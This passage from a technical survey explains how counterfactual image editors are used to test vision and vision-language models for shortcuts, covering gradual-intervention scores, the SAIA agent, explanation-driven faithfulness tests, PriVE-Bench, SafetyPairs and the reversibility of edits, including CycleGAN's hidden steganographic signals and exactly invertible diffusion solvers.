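The gradient at each step is computed from the outputs at neighbouring steps. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), shows that with only two steps the score is $|f(I_1)-f(I_0)|$, the absolute size of the effect in an ordinary edit test.

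The extra steps matter when the response rises and then falls. Suppose an editor changes a young person's hair from brown through grey to white. An age classifier might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 that the person is old, since young people also dye their hair white. Comparing only the first and last pictures gives an effect of zero. The gradients at the five steps are 0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3 and −0.3, so the score is 0.24.

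Random jitter in the outputs also produces a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. If the output had nothing to do with the edit, the real order would look like any other shuffle. Shuffling a steady response over many steps makes the curve much more jagged, because it puts distant values next to each other. They use a significance level of 0.01.

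For the main experiment, they trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One saw animals of all colours, one saw only dark cats and light dogs, and one saw only light cats and dark dogs. The network trained on dark cats and light dogs was right on 93.9% of test images with the same colour pattern and on 45.8% of those with the opposite pattern. They then darkened the fur of one light-furred dog and, separately, the background behind it. The last column of the table gives the average score for the reverse edit, which lightened the fur of every dark cat in the test set.

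| Training animals | Fur edit, one dog | Did the label flip? | Background edit, one dog | Fur edit, all dark cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | 0.0015 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | 0.0031 |

Both biased networks classified by fur colour rather than by animal. But the score for the single dog barely distinguishes them from the unbiased network, whose output also moved towards "cat" as the fur darkened, though never far enough to change the label. The averages over many cats separate the networks better, by a factor of two to three. The score also has no sign, so only the curve shows that the two biased networks moved in opposite directions.

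All six results for the single dog were significant, including the background effect of 0.00006, so significance in the permutation test is weak evidence that an effect is large enough to matter. The test also cannot detect an unrequested change that grows along with the requested one, such as a muzzle that narrows as the fur darkens. Scores are hard to compare between properties, because equal steps of the guidance scale may not be equal steps of darkness, and nobody knows how much fur darkening corresponds to a given amount of background darkening.

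Penzel and Denzler also compared how well the score and attribution maps predict whether an edit will change the model's output. For the network trained on dark cats, the score was right for 84% of the images and the best attribution method for 68%. The score had an advantage because it is calculated from the same outputs whose change it has to predict. The result still confirms that looking at the change in a heatmap is a poor substitute for looking at the change in the output.

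The method also works without a generative editor. In one experiment, Penzel and Denzler blended colourful patches into photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, and made the patches more opaque at each step. Such patches appear in many photographs of harmless moles. For four network designs, the score was between 9 and about 500 times as high when the training data included moles with patches as when it did not. As the patches became more visible, a ResNet18 trained with them began to classify the melanomas as healthy.

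In another experiment they filmed a toy elephant, a toy giraffe and a toy stegosaurus, each through a full rotation on a turntable, instead of editing images. They measured how closely CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a common space, matched each view to ten descriptions of the animal. The match was best when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Wrong animals scored highest near the angles where the right one scored lowest. All the effects were significant, and the results hardly depended on the wording of the description.

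Real photographs contain no traces of a generative editor, and the object stays the same throughout. But turning an elephant also hides its trunk or its legs, so part of the change in CLIP's output is reasonable because less of the animal is visible. Filming also works only for properties that someone can change by hand, such as the angle of a toy on a turntable, and not for properties like the presence of a pacemaker in a patient's chest.

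A score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to judge whether a person was young, and after each of 100 rounds of training they tested the networks by greying the hair in one photograph. One network, DenseNet121, classified the original photograph correctly every time, but its reliance on hair colour rose and fell sharply even late in training. A developer who retrains a model should therefore repeat the test.

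### SAIA, an agent that proposes and checks its own hypotheses

Penzel and Denzler need someone to name the property first, while LANCE works through a fixed menu of edits. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, have a language model choose each experiment in the light of the previous ones. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and writes short programs that call the tested model, an image generator and an editor. Given a tested model and a concept such as "teddy bear", it proceeds as follows:

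1. It retrieves the real photographs that the tested model scores highest for the concept and describes what they have in common.
2. It lists attributes that might explain the high scores.
3. It generates new images or edits existing ones to vary those attributes.
4. It runs the tested model on the images, revises the list, and repeats until it reaches a conclusion, for instance that the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
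5. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten new images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and for ten that should score low. All twenty contain a teddy bear, but only the first ten have the attribute.
6. The tested model scores the new images. If the two averages are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it examines the exceptions and starts another round.

In the teddy bear example, the check failed. Images of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the maximum of ten rounds costs about three dollars.

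To check the conclusions, the team needed models known to rely on particular attributes. They built 130 by combining two existing programs. One detects an object, such as a bird, and the other checks for an attribute, such as a beach. If the bird is there without the beach, the combined model lowers its score by a chosen amount. The 18 kinds of reliance included colour, material, background, and a person's age or sex. Some models were deliberately unusual, such as a detector that responded to aprons only when men wore them.

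The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of correct predictions on twenty images, ten that should score high according to SAIA's description and ten that should score low. The predictiveness score rose from round to round and came close to that of the true description. It stayed above the scores of three alternatives: describing the highest-scoring photographs without any experiments, running an agent without the final check, and taking the best of ten such agents. In a second comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. Where the built-in reliance was strong, it preferred SAIA's description over the alternatives in 59 to 62% of cases, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference.

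SAIA had more trouble with two attributes at once. The team built five models that required both attributes, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both in four of them. In five other models, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stops as soon as one attribute explains the scores. This is a serious weakness for shortcut testing because several real shortcuts often support the same answer, as in Alavi's pictures of cats and dogs.

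The final check is also less controlled than an edit test, because its twenty images are new pictures rather than pairs that differ in one feature. A generated picture of a classroom includes desks, children and indoor light, so a higher score for teachers in classrooms shows that the description predicts the model's behaviour, but not which of those things causes it. The editing in step 3 is better suited to that question, though it depends on the editor. SAIA is instructed to request replacements rather than removals, which is awkward when the hypothesis is about whether a pacemaker is present.

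All 130 models had a reliance to find, and the agent was instructed to look for one, so the benchmark doesn't estimate how often SAIA would report a shortcut in a model that has none. An agent that can try up to ten conclusions against small sets of images will sometimes pass its own check by luck. Repeating the comparison on fresh images, preferably with edited pairs, would help rule this out before anyone acts on a finding.

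Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. According to its reports, CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories, and YOLOv8, a detector trained on driving scenes, finds pedestrians more readily at crosswalks. If correct, the YOLOv8 finding would matter for the safety of people crossing elsewhere, and it is specific enough for engineers to test on real street photographs.

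### Editing what a model cites in its explanation

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It can also explain its answer, which gives a tester a list of features to edit. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a picture and then ask it to explain its answer. A language model picks out the visible features that the explanation cites, an editor changes one of them, and the team asks the question again with the edited picture.

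In one example, a model identifies a racket by its strings. When the editor replaces the strings with a solid, paddle-like surface, the model gives the same answer and still refers to the removed strings.

Before scoring a response, a program checks whether the edit stayed where it belonged. It locates the object to be changed and draws a slightly enlarged mask $M$ around it, using the edited picture if the object is new and the original otherwise. After aligning the two pictures, it marks each pixel $p$ as changed, $\Delta(p)=1$, if the colour, the edges or the local structure differ by more than a set amount. It then calculates the share of changed pixels inside and outside the mask:

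$$r_{\text{in}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\Delta(p),\qquad r_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{|\overline{M}|}\sum_{p\notin M}\Delta(p),$$

where $\overline{M}$ is the rest of the picture. The edit passes if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10% and $r_{\text{out}}$ below 30%. An edit that fails gets a second attempt, and the team excludes it if it fails again.

These limits are loose. In a million-pixel image with a mask covering a tenth of it, an edit could change 11,000 pixels inside the mask and 260,000 outside and still pass. The check catches cases where the editor did nothing or redrew the scene, but an edit that passes may still include many unrequested changes.

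A model's answer can stay the same after an edit and still be correct. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still recognise the car when the headlights are gone, but its explanation should no longer cite them. After each edit, a language model therefore judges whether the new answer fits the edited picture and whether the new explanation relies only on what is still visible. An edit counts as a success if both hold.

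The team ran the test on 300 pictures with questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, and edited each picture up to twice. The table's middle columns give the shares for the first edit, and the last column gives the overall success rate.

| Model | Answer fits | Explanation fits | Both, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 58% | 50% | 47% |
| Gemma3-27B | 62% | 46% | 44% |
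| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 67% | 62% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 61% | 60% |

All six models failed at least four edits in ten, and their explanations were worse than their answers. Spatial questions were the hardest, with success rates from 22% to 43%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The figures also depend on the judging model. Replacing it while keeping the same editor lowered Gemini's overall success rate from 60% to 54%, while changing the editor made a difference of only a point. A difference of a few points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

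A failure shows that the model used the picture incorrectly, but not exactly what went wrong. The model may have failed to detect the solid surface, or detected it but answered based on what rackets are usually like.

A passed test is even weaker evidence, and Ding and colleagues do not treat it as proof that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model calls a bird a gull because there is sea behind it, but explains the answer by the shape of the bill. The editor changes the bill. The model still answers "gull" and now cites the grey wings, which do support the answer. It passes, although the sea may have determined both answers. Even when an answer changes as it should, this shows only that the model is sensitive to the edited feature, not what computation connects the feature to the answer or what else would have changed it.

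### Pictures that contradict expectations

Ding and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B count the axles of vehicles in 48 driving pictures. It was right for 69% of the originals and 34.5% of the edited versions. The model may be relying on the usual number of axles for each type of vehicle rather than on the details of the picture, which would make vehicle type a shortcut.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which tests for this directly. It has 722 ordinary pictures and 1,469 altered ones in which something contradicts expectation: an animal is missing a part, a bird has the wrong number of wings, or a familiar logo has a different layout. Each question has a correct answer and an answer that would normally be right. The scoring distinguishes errors that match the normal answer, such as reporting two wings on a three-winged bird, from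 other errors, such as a vague reply.

GPT-5 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, 51.3% of its answers were the expected but wrong ones, and 2.0% were other errors. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The six open models answered between 27.5% and 40.3% of the questions correctly on the altered pictures, and most of their errors were also the expected answers. Counting was the hardest task, and on average 77.9% of the answers to it matched expectation.

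Showing the ordinary and altered pictures together raised accuracy for seven of the eight models, by 7.8 points for GPT-5 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, but lowered it by 8.0 for Gemma-3-12B. Adding an enlarged view of the altered region raised accuracy by 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, using a zoomed panel, and by 4.5 for GPT-5, using a crop. For the open models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. Difficulty seeing small details can therefore explain only part of the errors.

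Two features of the design push the error rates up. The prompts in the main test remind the model of the usual fact before asking the question, so the error rates reflect a stress test rather than everyday use. The altered pictures may also be faulty, and here, as in the RadEdit test, a failed edit looks like a shortcut in the model. If an image generator trained on millions of two-winged birds draws only two wings, a model that answers "two" is right but the benchmark marks it wrong. Sun and colleagues filtered the pictures for quality, but they acknowledge that generated images may inherit this kind of bias.

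One group of pictures does not have this problem. To make them, Sun and colleagues took two kinds of MRI scan of the same brain, already aligned, and copied the tumour region from one into the other. This is an exact edit, like pasting a bird onto a new background. The questions are about whether the tumour and the surrounding tissue come from the same kind of scan, so they test visual perception rather than diagnosis.

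### Filtering out failed edits with questions

In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) wanted to make pairs of pictures that differ only in whether they break a written content policy, such as a photograph with a weapon and the same photograph without it. Nobody can closely inspect thousands of edited pictures, so they used a vision-language model as a validator and asked it simple questions.

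For each edit, a language model reads a caption of the original image and the edit instruction, then writes about five yes-or-no questions with their expected answers. The questions cover both what should have changed, such as whether the person is holding a gun, and what should have stayed the same, such as whether the person is standing in front of a brick wall. GPT-4o then looks at the edited image and answers them. The edit is rejected if any answer differs from the expected one. In one case, a question about a flag revealed that the editor had changed it unnecessarily.

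The pairs are meant to test whether vision-language models can tell safe pictures from unsafe ones. If the validator had to decide whether the edited picture was safe, it would need the same ability, and its mistakes would end up in the labels. Questions about concrete things, such as whether a gun is visible, mostly avoid this problem.

The filter rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers then inspected the rest and removed the 23% of those that did not match the instruction either. Out of every 1,000 edits, about 280 passed the filter and about 215 also passed the inspection. The final collection has 1,510 pairs.

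Eight models received the relevant policy and judged the pictures. Gemma 3 (4B) had the highest accuracy, at 73.0%, and GPT-4o reached 63.1%. The most common error on a pair was to call both pictures safe, so the models often missed the one detail that made one of them unsafe. Accuracy on single pictures would not have shown this pattern.

Questions check only the facts that somebody thought to include. If none of them mentions the lighting, an edit that darkens the whole room will pass. A mask of the kind that Ding and colleagues use would detect the darkening without identifying it as a change in lighting, but it would miss a gun that had turned into a different gun, because that change stays inside the mask. The two checks catch different failures, and an automated test can run both on every edit before giving the image to the tested model.

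## Why a large edit cannot be undone

Checks that use masks or questions compare the edited picture with the original. Developers of editors also check cycle consistency, by having the editor reverse its own edit and measuring how closely the result matches the original. This check needs no labels or human readers, but an edit that replaces most of a picture usually fails it, even when the edit is good enough for a shortcut test. Some useless editors also pass the check.

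### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

*Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns three properties from Pearl's theory of causation into measurements for image editors. It separates a picture's recorded features, such as "waterbird" and "lake", from everything else in it. Here $a$ denotes the recorded features of a picture $x$, $a^*$ the requested features, and $h(x,a,a^*)$ the picture the editor returns.

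Composition means that a request for the features the picture already has leaves it unchanged:

$$h(x,a,a)=x .$$

Reversibility is another name for cycle consistency:

$$h\big(h(x,a,a^*),\,a^*,\,a\big)=x .$$

Effectiveness means that the edited picture really has the requested features. If $A$ reads the features off a picture without error, then

$$A\big(h(x,a,a^*)\big)=a^* .$$

Real editors only come close to these ideals, so Monteiro and colleagues measure how far they miss. With $d$ for a distance between pictures, such as the absolute difference between their pixels, and $r(x,a,a^*)$ for one round trip there and back, the measurements are

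$$\text{composition}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\,h^{(m)}(x,a,a)\big),$$

$$\text{reversibility}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\,r^{(m)}(x,a,a^*)\big),$$

$$\text{effectiveness}_k=d_k\big(\hat A_k(h_k(x,a_k,a_k^*)),\,a_k^*\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of repetitions. A blur too faint to notice after one request for no change may be obvious after ten. In the last line, $h_k$ changes only feature $k$, $\hat A_k$ is a program or trained classifier that estimates that feature, and $d_k$ compares the estimate with the request. For a categorical feature, $d_k$ is usually the classifier's accuracy.

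Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to measure because the classifier may itself use a shortcut. Monteiro and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose colour nearly always indicated the digit. It was right 90.7% of the time on digits with random colours, compared with 99.2% for a classifier trained on random colours. Resampling the training data so that colour and digit were independent raised accuracy to 96.7%.

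### When the reverse edit is guaranteed to work

In Pearl's theory, computing a counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose a process $g$ forms a picture $x$ from its recorded features $a$ and its unrecorded details $\varepsilon$, so that $x=g(\varepsilon,a)$.

1. Infer the details $\varepsilon$ from the picture and its features.
2. Change the feature of interest, which turns $a$ into $a^*$.
3. Regenerate the picture with the same details: $x^*=g(\varepsilon,a^*)$.

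If $g$ is invertible, only one set of details fits any given picture and features, and the first step finds it exactly. The reverse edit then starts from $x^*$, infers the same $\varepsilon$, and regenerates the original:

$$g\big(g^{-1}(x^*,a^*),\,a\big)=g(\varepsilon,a)=x .$$

If several sets of details fit the same picture, the editor has to pick one, and the reverse edit may pick another.

For example, an editor might change the background of a bird photo from a lake to a forest. The details $\varepsilon$ would have to include both the shape of the shoreline and the positions of the trees that would have stood there if the place had been a forest. The lake picture gives almost no information about those trees, so the editor has to invent them. The resulting forest picture has no shoreline, so the reverse edit has to invent one.

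An edit that cannot be undone does not violate Pearl's reversibility axiom, which is about variables that influence each other in a loop. In a model without such loops, the axiom follows from composition. Monteiro and colleagues derive the stricter requirement, that reversing an edit must restore the original image, only for invertible processes. They assume invertibility in their experiments but caution that in most real settings it is hard to know whether it holds. A failure to restore the original may therefore come from a poor editor or from a process that is not invertible.

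### What a large edit throws away

Suppose an inpainting editor deletes the lake and draws a forest using only the bird and the word "forest". The reverse edit receives the bird, the forest and the word "lake". Since the old lake had no influence on the new trees, the trees carry no information about it. With $s$ for the original lake, $b$ for the bird and $x'$ for the forest picture,

$$p(s\mid x',\text{"lake"})=p(s\mid b,\text{"lake"}).$$

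We can infer no more about the original lake from the forest picture than from the bird alone. A better editor would produce a more convincing lake, but that lake would match the original only by luck.

An invented calculation shows how the size of the edit matters. Let brightness run from 0 to 1, and suppose that a pixel in scenes of this kind has a variance of 0.04. If the restored region is an independent draw from the same distribution, the expected squared difference from the original is the sum of the two variances:

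$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big]=0.04+0.04=0.08 .$$

Nothing has changed outside the edited region, so the average error over the whole image is 0.08 times the share of the image that the edit covers. This gives 0.0016 for an edit covering 2% of the image and 0.056 for one covering 70%, which is 35 times as large even though the reverse edit did equally well inside both regions.

The real difference in error is probably larger, because the surroundings of a small hole limit what can plausibly fill it. For example, the ribs and the edge of the lung continue behind a pacemaker from one side to the other. In a hole covering 70% of the image, most pixels are far from any surviving pixel, so the surroundings limit them less. If context reduced the variance in the small hole to 0.01, the error there would be 0.02 and the average over the whole image would be 0.0004, which is 1/140 of the average for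 the large edit.

Squared error is also biased toward blurry fills, which can mislead anyone comparing editors. Filling the region with the average of all lakes would produce a blur, but its expected error would be 0.04 per pixel, half that of a realistic lake.

Some editors use the original image when they generate the new region. RoentMod, for example, starts from a noisy version of the whole X-ray, so the broad shapes survive and a reverse edit can use them. The argument applies fully only to content that the editor replaces without using the original.

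### What a failed return trip means for the test

Both outputs compared in a shortcut test exist before anyone attempts a reverse edit, so a reverse edit that produces a different lake doesn't affect the comparison. The test requires that the bird stay the same and the background really change, and restoring the old background helps with neither.

However, the location of the error matters. If the bird's bill is shorter after the reverse edit, one of the two edits altered the core feature, and the tester should find out which. The simplest check is to compare the bird in the original with the bird in the forest picture, which requires no reverse edit. A reversal score averaged over the whole image helps little here, because the new lake affects it far more than the bill does.

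### Good scores from useless editors

An editor that returns every picture unchanged has perfect composition and reversibility. Monteiro and colleagues tested one on coloured digits, along with its opposite, an editor that ignores the original and draws a new digit with the requested features. The table's other two editors are ordinary. The variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from the code and the requested features. The generative adversarial network (GAN) learns by competing with a second network that tries to detect its output. Lower is better for both kinds of error.

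| Editor | Composition error | Requested digit present | Reversal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Ignores the original | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

The first editor produces the requested digit at about the chance rate, because one request in ten is for the digit already there. It would still rank first if editors were judged on reversal error alone. After ten requests for no change, the VAE's composition error had risen from 5.98 to 17.36. That is close to the error of the editor that ignores the original, so almost nothing of the starting picture remained.

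An editor can therefore score well on reversibility by changing the image too little. Measuring effectiveness reveals this fault, so a tester should always consider both measures together. The next case is harder to detect because the editor visibly changes the image and still recovers the original.

### The hidden signal in CycleGAN

CycleGAN, introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched examples. It trains two networks together, $F$ from the first kind to the second and $G$ in the other direction. Their outputs have to look realistic, and a cycle loss penalises them when a round trip does not return the original:

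$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert+\lVert F(G(y))-y\rVert .$$

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. When the networks turned new photographs into maps and back, the results were almost identical to the originals. The networks should have been unable to restore a photograph exactly, because a map omits details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs fit the same map. In one photograph, a pattern of black dots on a white roof returned perfectly, although the map showed plain grey there.

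The map contained the information in a form too faint to notice. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast, areas that had looked uniform showed fine variation that genuine maps lacked. They then added random noise to the maps before converting them back into photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the results almost as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did much less harm. Most of the information was evidently in the map's finest detail rather than in the streets and blocks a person would read.

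Chu and colleagues also pasted a tree onto a field in two different places and recorded how each tree changed the map. Each change spread well beyond the tree. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees, so the changes acted like parts of a code that could be combined.

They compare this signal to an adversarial example, a small input change designed to control a network's output. For almost any map, they could find an imperceptible change that made $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed became smaller as training went on. The cycle loss had trained one network to write such signals and the other to respond to them.

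An edited picture that appears to show a forest instead of a lake may still contain a coded version of the lake, which could distort a shortcut test in two ways. If the tested model relies on water and can extract some of the remaining information, its output will change too little and the test will underestimate the shortcut. The code could also disturb the model's output in a way unrelated to the lake, and the tester would then wrongly attribute the effect to the background.

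A faint signal can matter because its effects add up over many pixels. As an illustration, take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Suppose the signal changes each value by 0.01, and the logit margin changes by 0.002 for each unit of change in a value. If all the changes push the margin in the same direction, the total is

$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times 0.002\approx 3.0 ,$$

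enough to reverse many predictions. If the directions are random, the typical total is only $0.01\times0.002\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.008$. The signal is harmless unless it happens to line up with what the tested model responds to. That is more likely if the editor's training used the tested model's own output, as the training of editors for counterfactual explanations often does.

Chu and colleagues did not run a separate classifier on their maps, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The detectors that recognised file formats and traces of redrawing show that classifiers can respond to such signals. Slight noise destroys the code, so a tester can add the same noise to both the original and the edited picture and repeat the comparison. If the measured effect changes a lot but the model's accuracy on real pictures does not, the faint signal probably contributed to the effect.

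### Cycle losses after CycleGAN

Around 2020, researchers began to build medical counterfactual editors on the CycleGAN design, in which one network turns diseased scans into healthy-looking ones and another turns them back. The first step removes detail that the second must restore, as happens when a photograph is turned into a map and back. Many patterns of pneumonia can correspond to the same healthy-looking lung, but the cycle loss penalises any difference from the original pattern. This encourages the first network to hide a code for that pattern in the healthy-looking scan.

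One way to reduce this pressure is to compare summaries of the pictures instead of their pixels. In *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) encode a picture $x$ with features $a$ as a distribution over short codes $z$, generate the edited picture $x'$ with features $a'$, and encode that as well. During training they penalise the difference between the two distributions:

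$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(z\mid x,a)\ \big\|\ q(z\mid x',a')\,\big].$$

The loss includes a penalty for changing whatever the code captures about the individual. A separate term requires the edited picture to look like real ones with the new features, and without the penalty, the editor could satisfy that term with a picture of somebody else. The penalty does not require every pixel to be recoverable.

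Recent editors that follow written instructions use cycle losses too. In *Bootstrap Your Generator*, Tewel, Atzmon and colleagues (2026) train an editor without before-and-after pairs of pictures. A frozen text-to-image model provides the direction in which the picture should change, and a cycle loss trains the editor to recover the source when given the reverse instruction. They accept that editing discards some information and use the cycle loss to discourage discarding it needlessly. To see what each part of the method contributed, they removed the parts one at a time and had a vision-language model score the results out of 10.

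| Version of the editor | Edit success | Source preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.32 | 7.62 |
| Without the cycle loss | 8.98 | 7.23 |
| Without guidance from the text-to-image model | 0.63 | 9.77 |

The cycle loss improved preservation by 0.38 points and lowered edit success by 0.67. Without the guidance that pushes towards the requested change, the editor learned to return its input, like the do-nothing editor in the digit experiment. The complete editor was about as good at changing backgrounds as FLUX-Kontext, an editor trained on pairs, with overall scores of 6.69 and 6.93. It was much worse at removing objects, scoring 1.91 against 6.94, which limits its use for tests that remove a suspected feature. Tewel and colleagues blame the captions, since a caption for a picture without a cat simply does not mention a cat.

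A correction can also work while an existing editor is running, with no further training. Lu, Guo and Guo (2026), in *Consistent-Inversion*, start from editors that turn the source picture into noise step by step, store the intermediate states, and then remove the noise under a new description. At a few early steps, they take the partly edited state $z_k^{+}$, turn it back into noise, and denoise it under the source description to get $z_k^{*}$. If the edit had preserved the structure of the source, this would match the stored source state $z_k^{-}$. They add a fraction $\lambda_k$ of the difference, typically half, to the edited state:

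$$z_k^{+}\leftarrow z_k^{+}+\lambda_k\,(z_k^{-}-z_k^{*}).$$

Reversibility can be measured by editing the finished picture back and comparing it with the source using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, scaled here so that 100 means identical. Basic inversion scored 49.65 and took 5.16 seconds per image. Direct Inversion, which reuses the stored states, scored 68.86 in 5.85 seconds. Adding the correction raised the score to 69.30 and the time to only 6.05 seconds, so most of the improvement came from reusing the states.

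In a test of 80 background changes with a newer image generator, the correction reduced the perceptual distance between the edited picture and the source from 0.529 to 0.479. For a shortcut test that is not clearly an improvement, because a new background is supposed to make the picture different. The more relevant distance, measured outside the region to be edited, fell from 0.187 to 0.171. The pictures' match to the requested description hardly changed. Lu and colleagues recommend a weaker correction when the new picture needs a different layout, since a strong one may suppress the change.

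### Stronger edits are harder to reverse

Editors without a cycle loss also have a conflict between changing a picture and being able to restore it. One cause is guidance, which strengthens the effect of the request. Many diffusion editors infer a picture's details without guidance but apply it when they regenerate the picture. The two steps are then no longer inverses, and the mismatch grows with the guidance scale.

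*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) measured this on handwritten digits. Its spatial editor stores a picture's details as a noise image, and its semantic editor also stores a short code for the picture's overall character. DiffSCM is an earlier diffusion editor. The errors are multiplied by 100.

| Editor | Guidance scale | Requested digit present | Composition error | Reversal error |
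|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSCM | Uses a separate classifier | 17.0% | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| Spatial | 1.5 | 99.6% | 0.62 | 2.56 |
| Spatial | 3 | 99.95% | 1.92 | 3.42 |
| Semantic | 1.5 | 97.5% | 0.34 | 2.53 |
| Semantic | 3 | 99.9% | 1.20 | 3.17 |

DiffSCM has the lowest reversal error because it seldom makes the requested change. In the spatial editor, doubling the guidance scale increased the reversal error by a third but the share of successful edits by only 0.3 percentage points. There is little reason to use a higher guidance scale when 99.6% of the edits already succeed.

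Rasal and colleagues also tested the method of Wu and colleagues. In a version of the task that also recorded the slant, thickness and brightness of the digits, the method's reversal error after a change of digit was 0.99, compared with 5.70 for the spatial editor at a guidance scale of 3. It produced the right digit less often, in 94.6% of cases against the spatial editor's 99.9%. But in the simpler version used for the table, its reversal error was 6.71, higher than that of any editor listed, so comparing codes does not always make pixels recoverable.

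Monteiro and colleagues found a similar conflict in an editor for photographs of faces, where keeping more of the original made it easier to reconstruct but harder to change. The editor describes each face with 42 groups of hidden variables. When it kept all 42 from the original while changing a smile, the composition error was 3.7 and the score for getting the smile right was 0.85 out of 1. When it kept only 8, the error rose to 20.9 and the score to 0.93.

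Guidance can also damage features that nobody asked to change, and this matters more for a shortcut test than a lost background. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that ordinary guidance strengthens every feature in the request, including the ones that should stay as they are. When they changed the density of the breast tissue in a mammogram, circular skin markers also multiplied, and the extra markers were still there after the reverse edit. Their remedy gives each group of features $m$ its own strength $\omega_m$:

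$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\varnothing+\sum_m \omega_m\,(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_\varnothing).$$

Here $\varepsilon_\varnothing$ is the noise predicted without any request and $\varepsilon_m$ is the noise predicted from group $m$ alone. Using a high strength for the edited feature and a low one for the rest reduced the reversal error. On chest X-rays edited to change the patient's apparent sex, it also reduced the unintended strengthening of other features from 10.7 points to 0.6, measured by the ranking scores of separate classifiers. The user has to list the features and sort them into groups, so the method cannot protect unlisted features.

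### Diffusion solvers that run backwards exactly

Some of the error in a round trip is purely numerical. A diffusion editor turns a picture into noise by following a curve in small straight steps, and the same steps in reverse do not land on quite the same points. Blasingame and Liu (2026), in *Rex*, remove this error with a solver whose steps have exact inverses. It carries two copies of the picture, $x$ and $\hat x$, and updates each with the help of the other. Let $\Phi_h$ be the change that an ordinary solver would make in a step of size $h$. In simplified form, one step is

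$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\Phi_h(\hat x_n),\qquad \hat x_{n+1}=\hat x_n-\Phi_{-h}(x_{n+1}),$$

and the way back is

$$\hat x_n=\hat x_{n+1}+\Phi_{-h}(x_{n+1}),\qquad x_n=x_{n+1}-\Phi_h(\hat x_n).$$

For a picture with a single pixel of value 1, with $\Phi_h(x)=hx$ and $h=0.1$, an ordinary solver steps forward to 1.1 and back to 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99, an error of 0.01. The paired solver steps forward to $x=1.1$ and $\hat x=1.11$. Stepping back, it recovers first $\hat x=1.11-0.11=1$ and then $x=1.1-0.1=1$, with no error.

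The drawback is that each step runs the underlying solver twice. In tests that converted 100 real images to noise and back, the simplest version of Rex was more accurate than every competing method, often by a factor of ten or more. Blasingame and Liu measured accuracy in the compressed representation that the image generator works in, so the figures exclude the loss from compressing the picture.

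Blasingame and Liu also edited pictures by partly converting them to noise under the original caption and regenerating them under a new one. The perceptual distance from the original was 0.107 for the best version of Rex, 0.140 for O-BELM (the best of the earlier reversible solvers) and 0.214 for DDIM (the standard solver). Rex's edits matched the requested captions at least as well as DDIM's. Another reversible solver, EDICT, returned pictures that looked the same as the originals, so Blasingame and Liu left it out of the comparison. These distances measure how much the edit changed the picture, not how well a reverse edit would restore it.

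In principle, an exact solver can undo even a large edit. If the editor converts the lake picture fully to noise and builds the forest from that noise, the lake picture determines where every tree stands. The information-loss argument does not apply here, because it assumes the forest is independent of the lake. Running all the steps backwards would recover the original.

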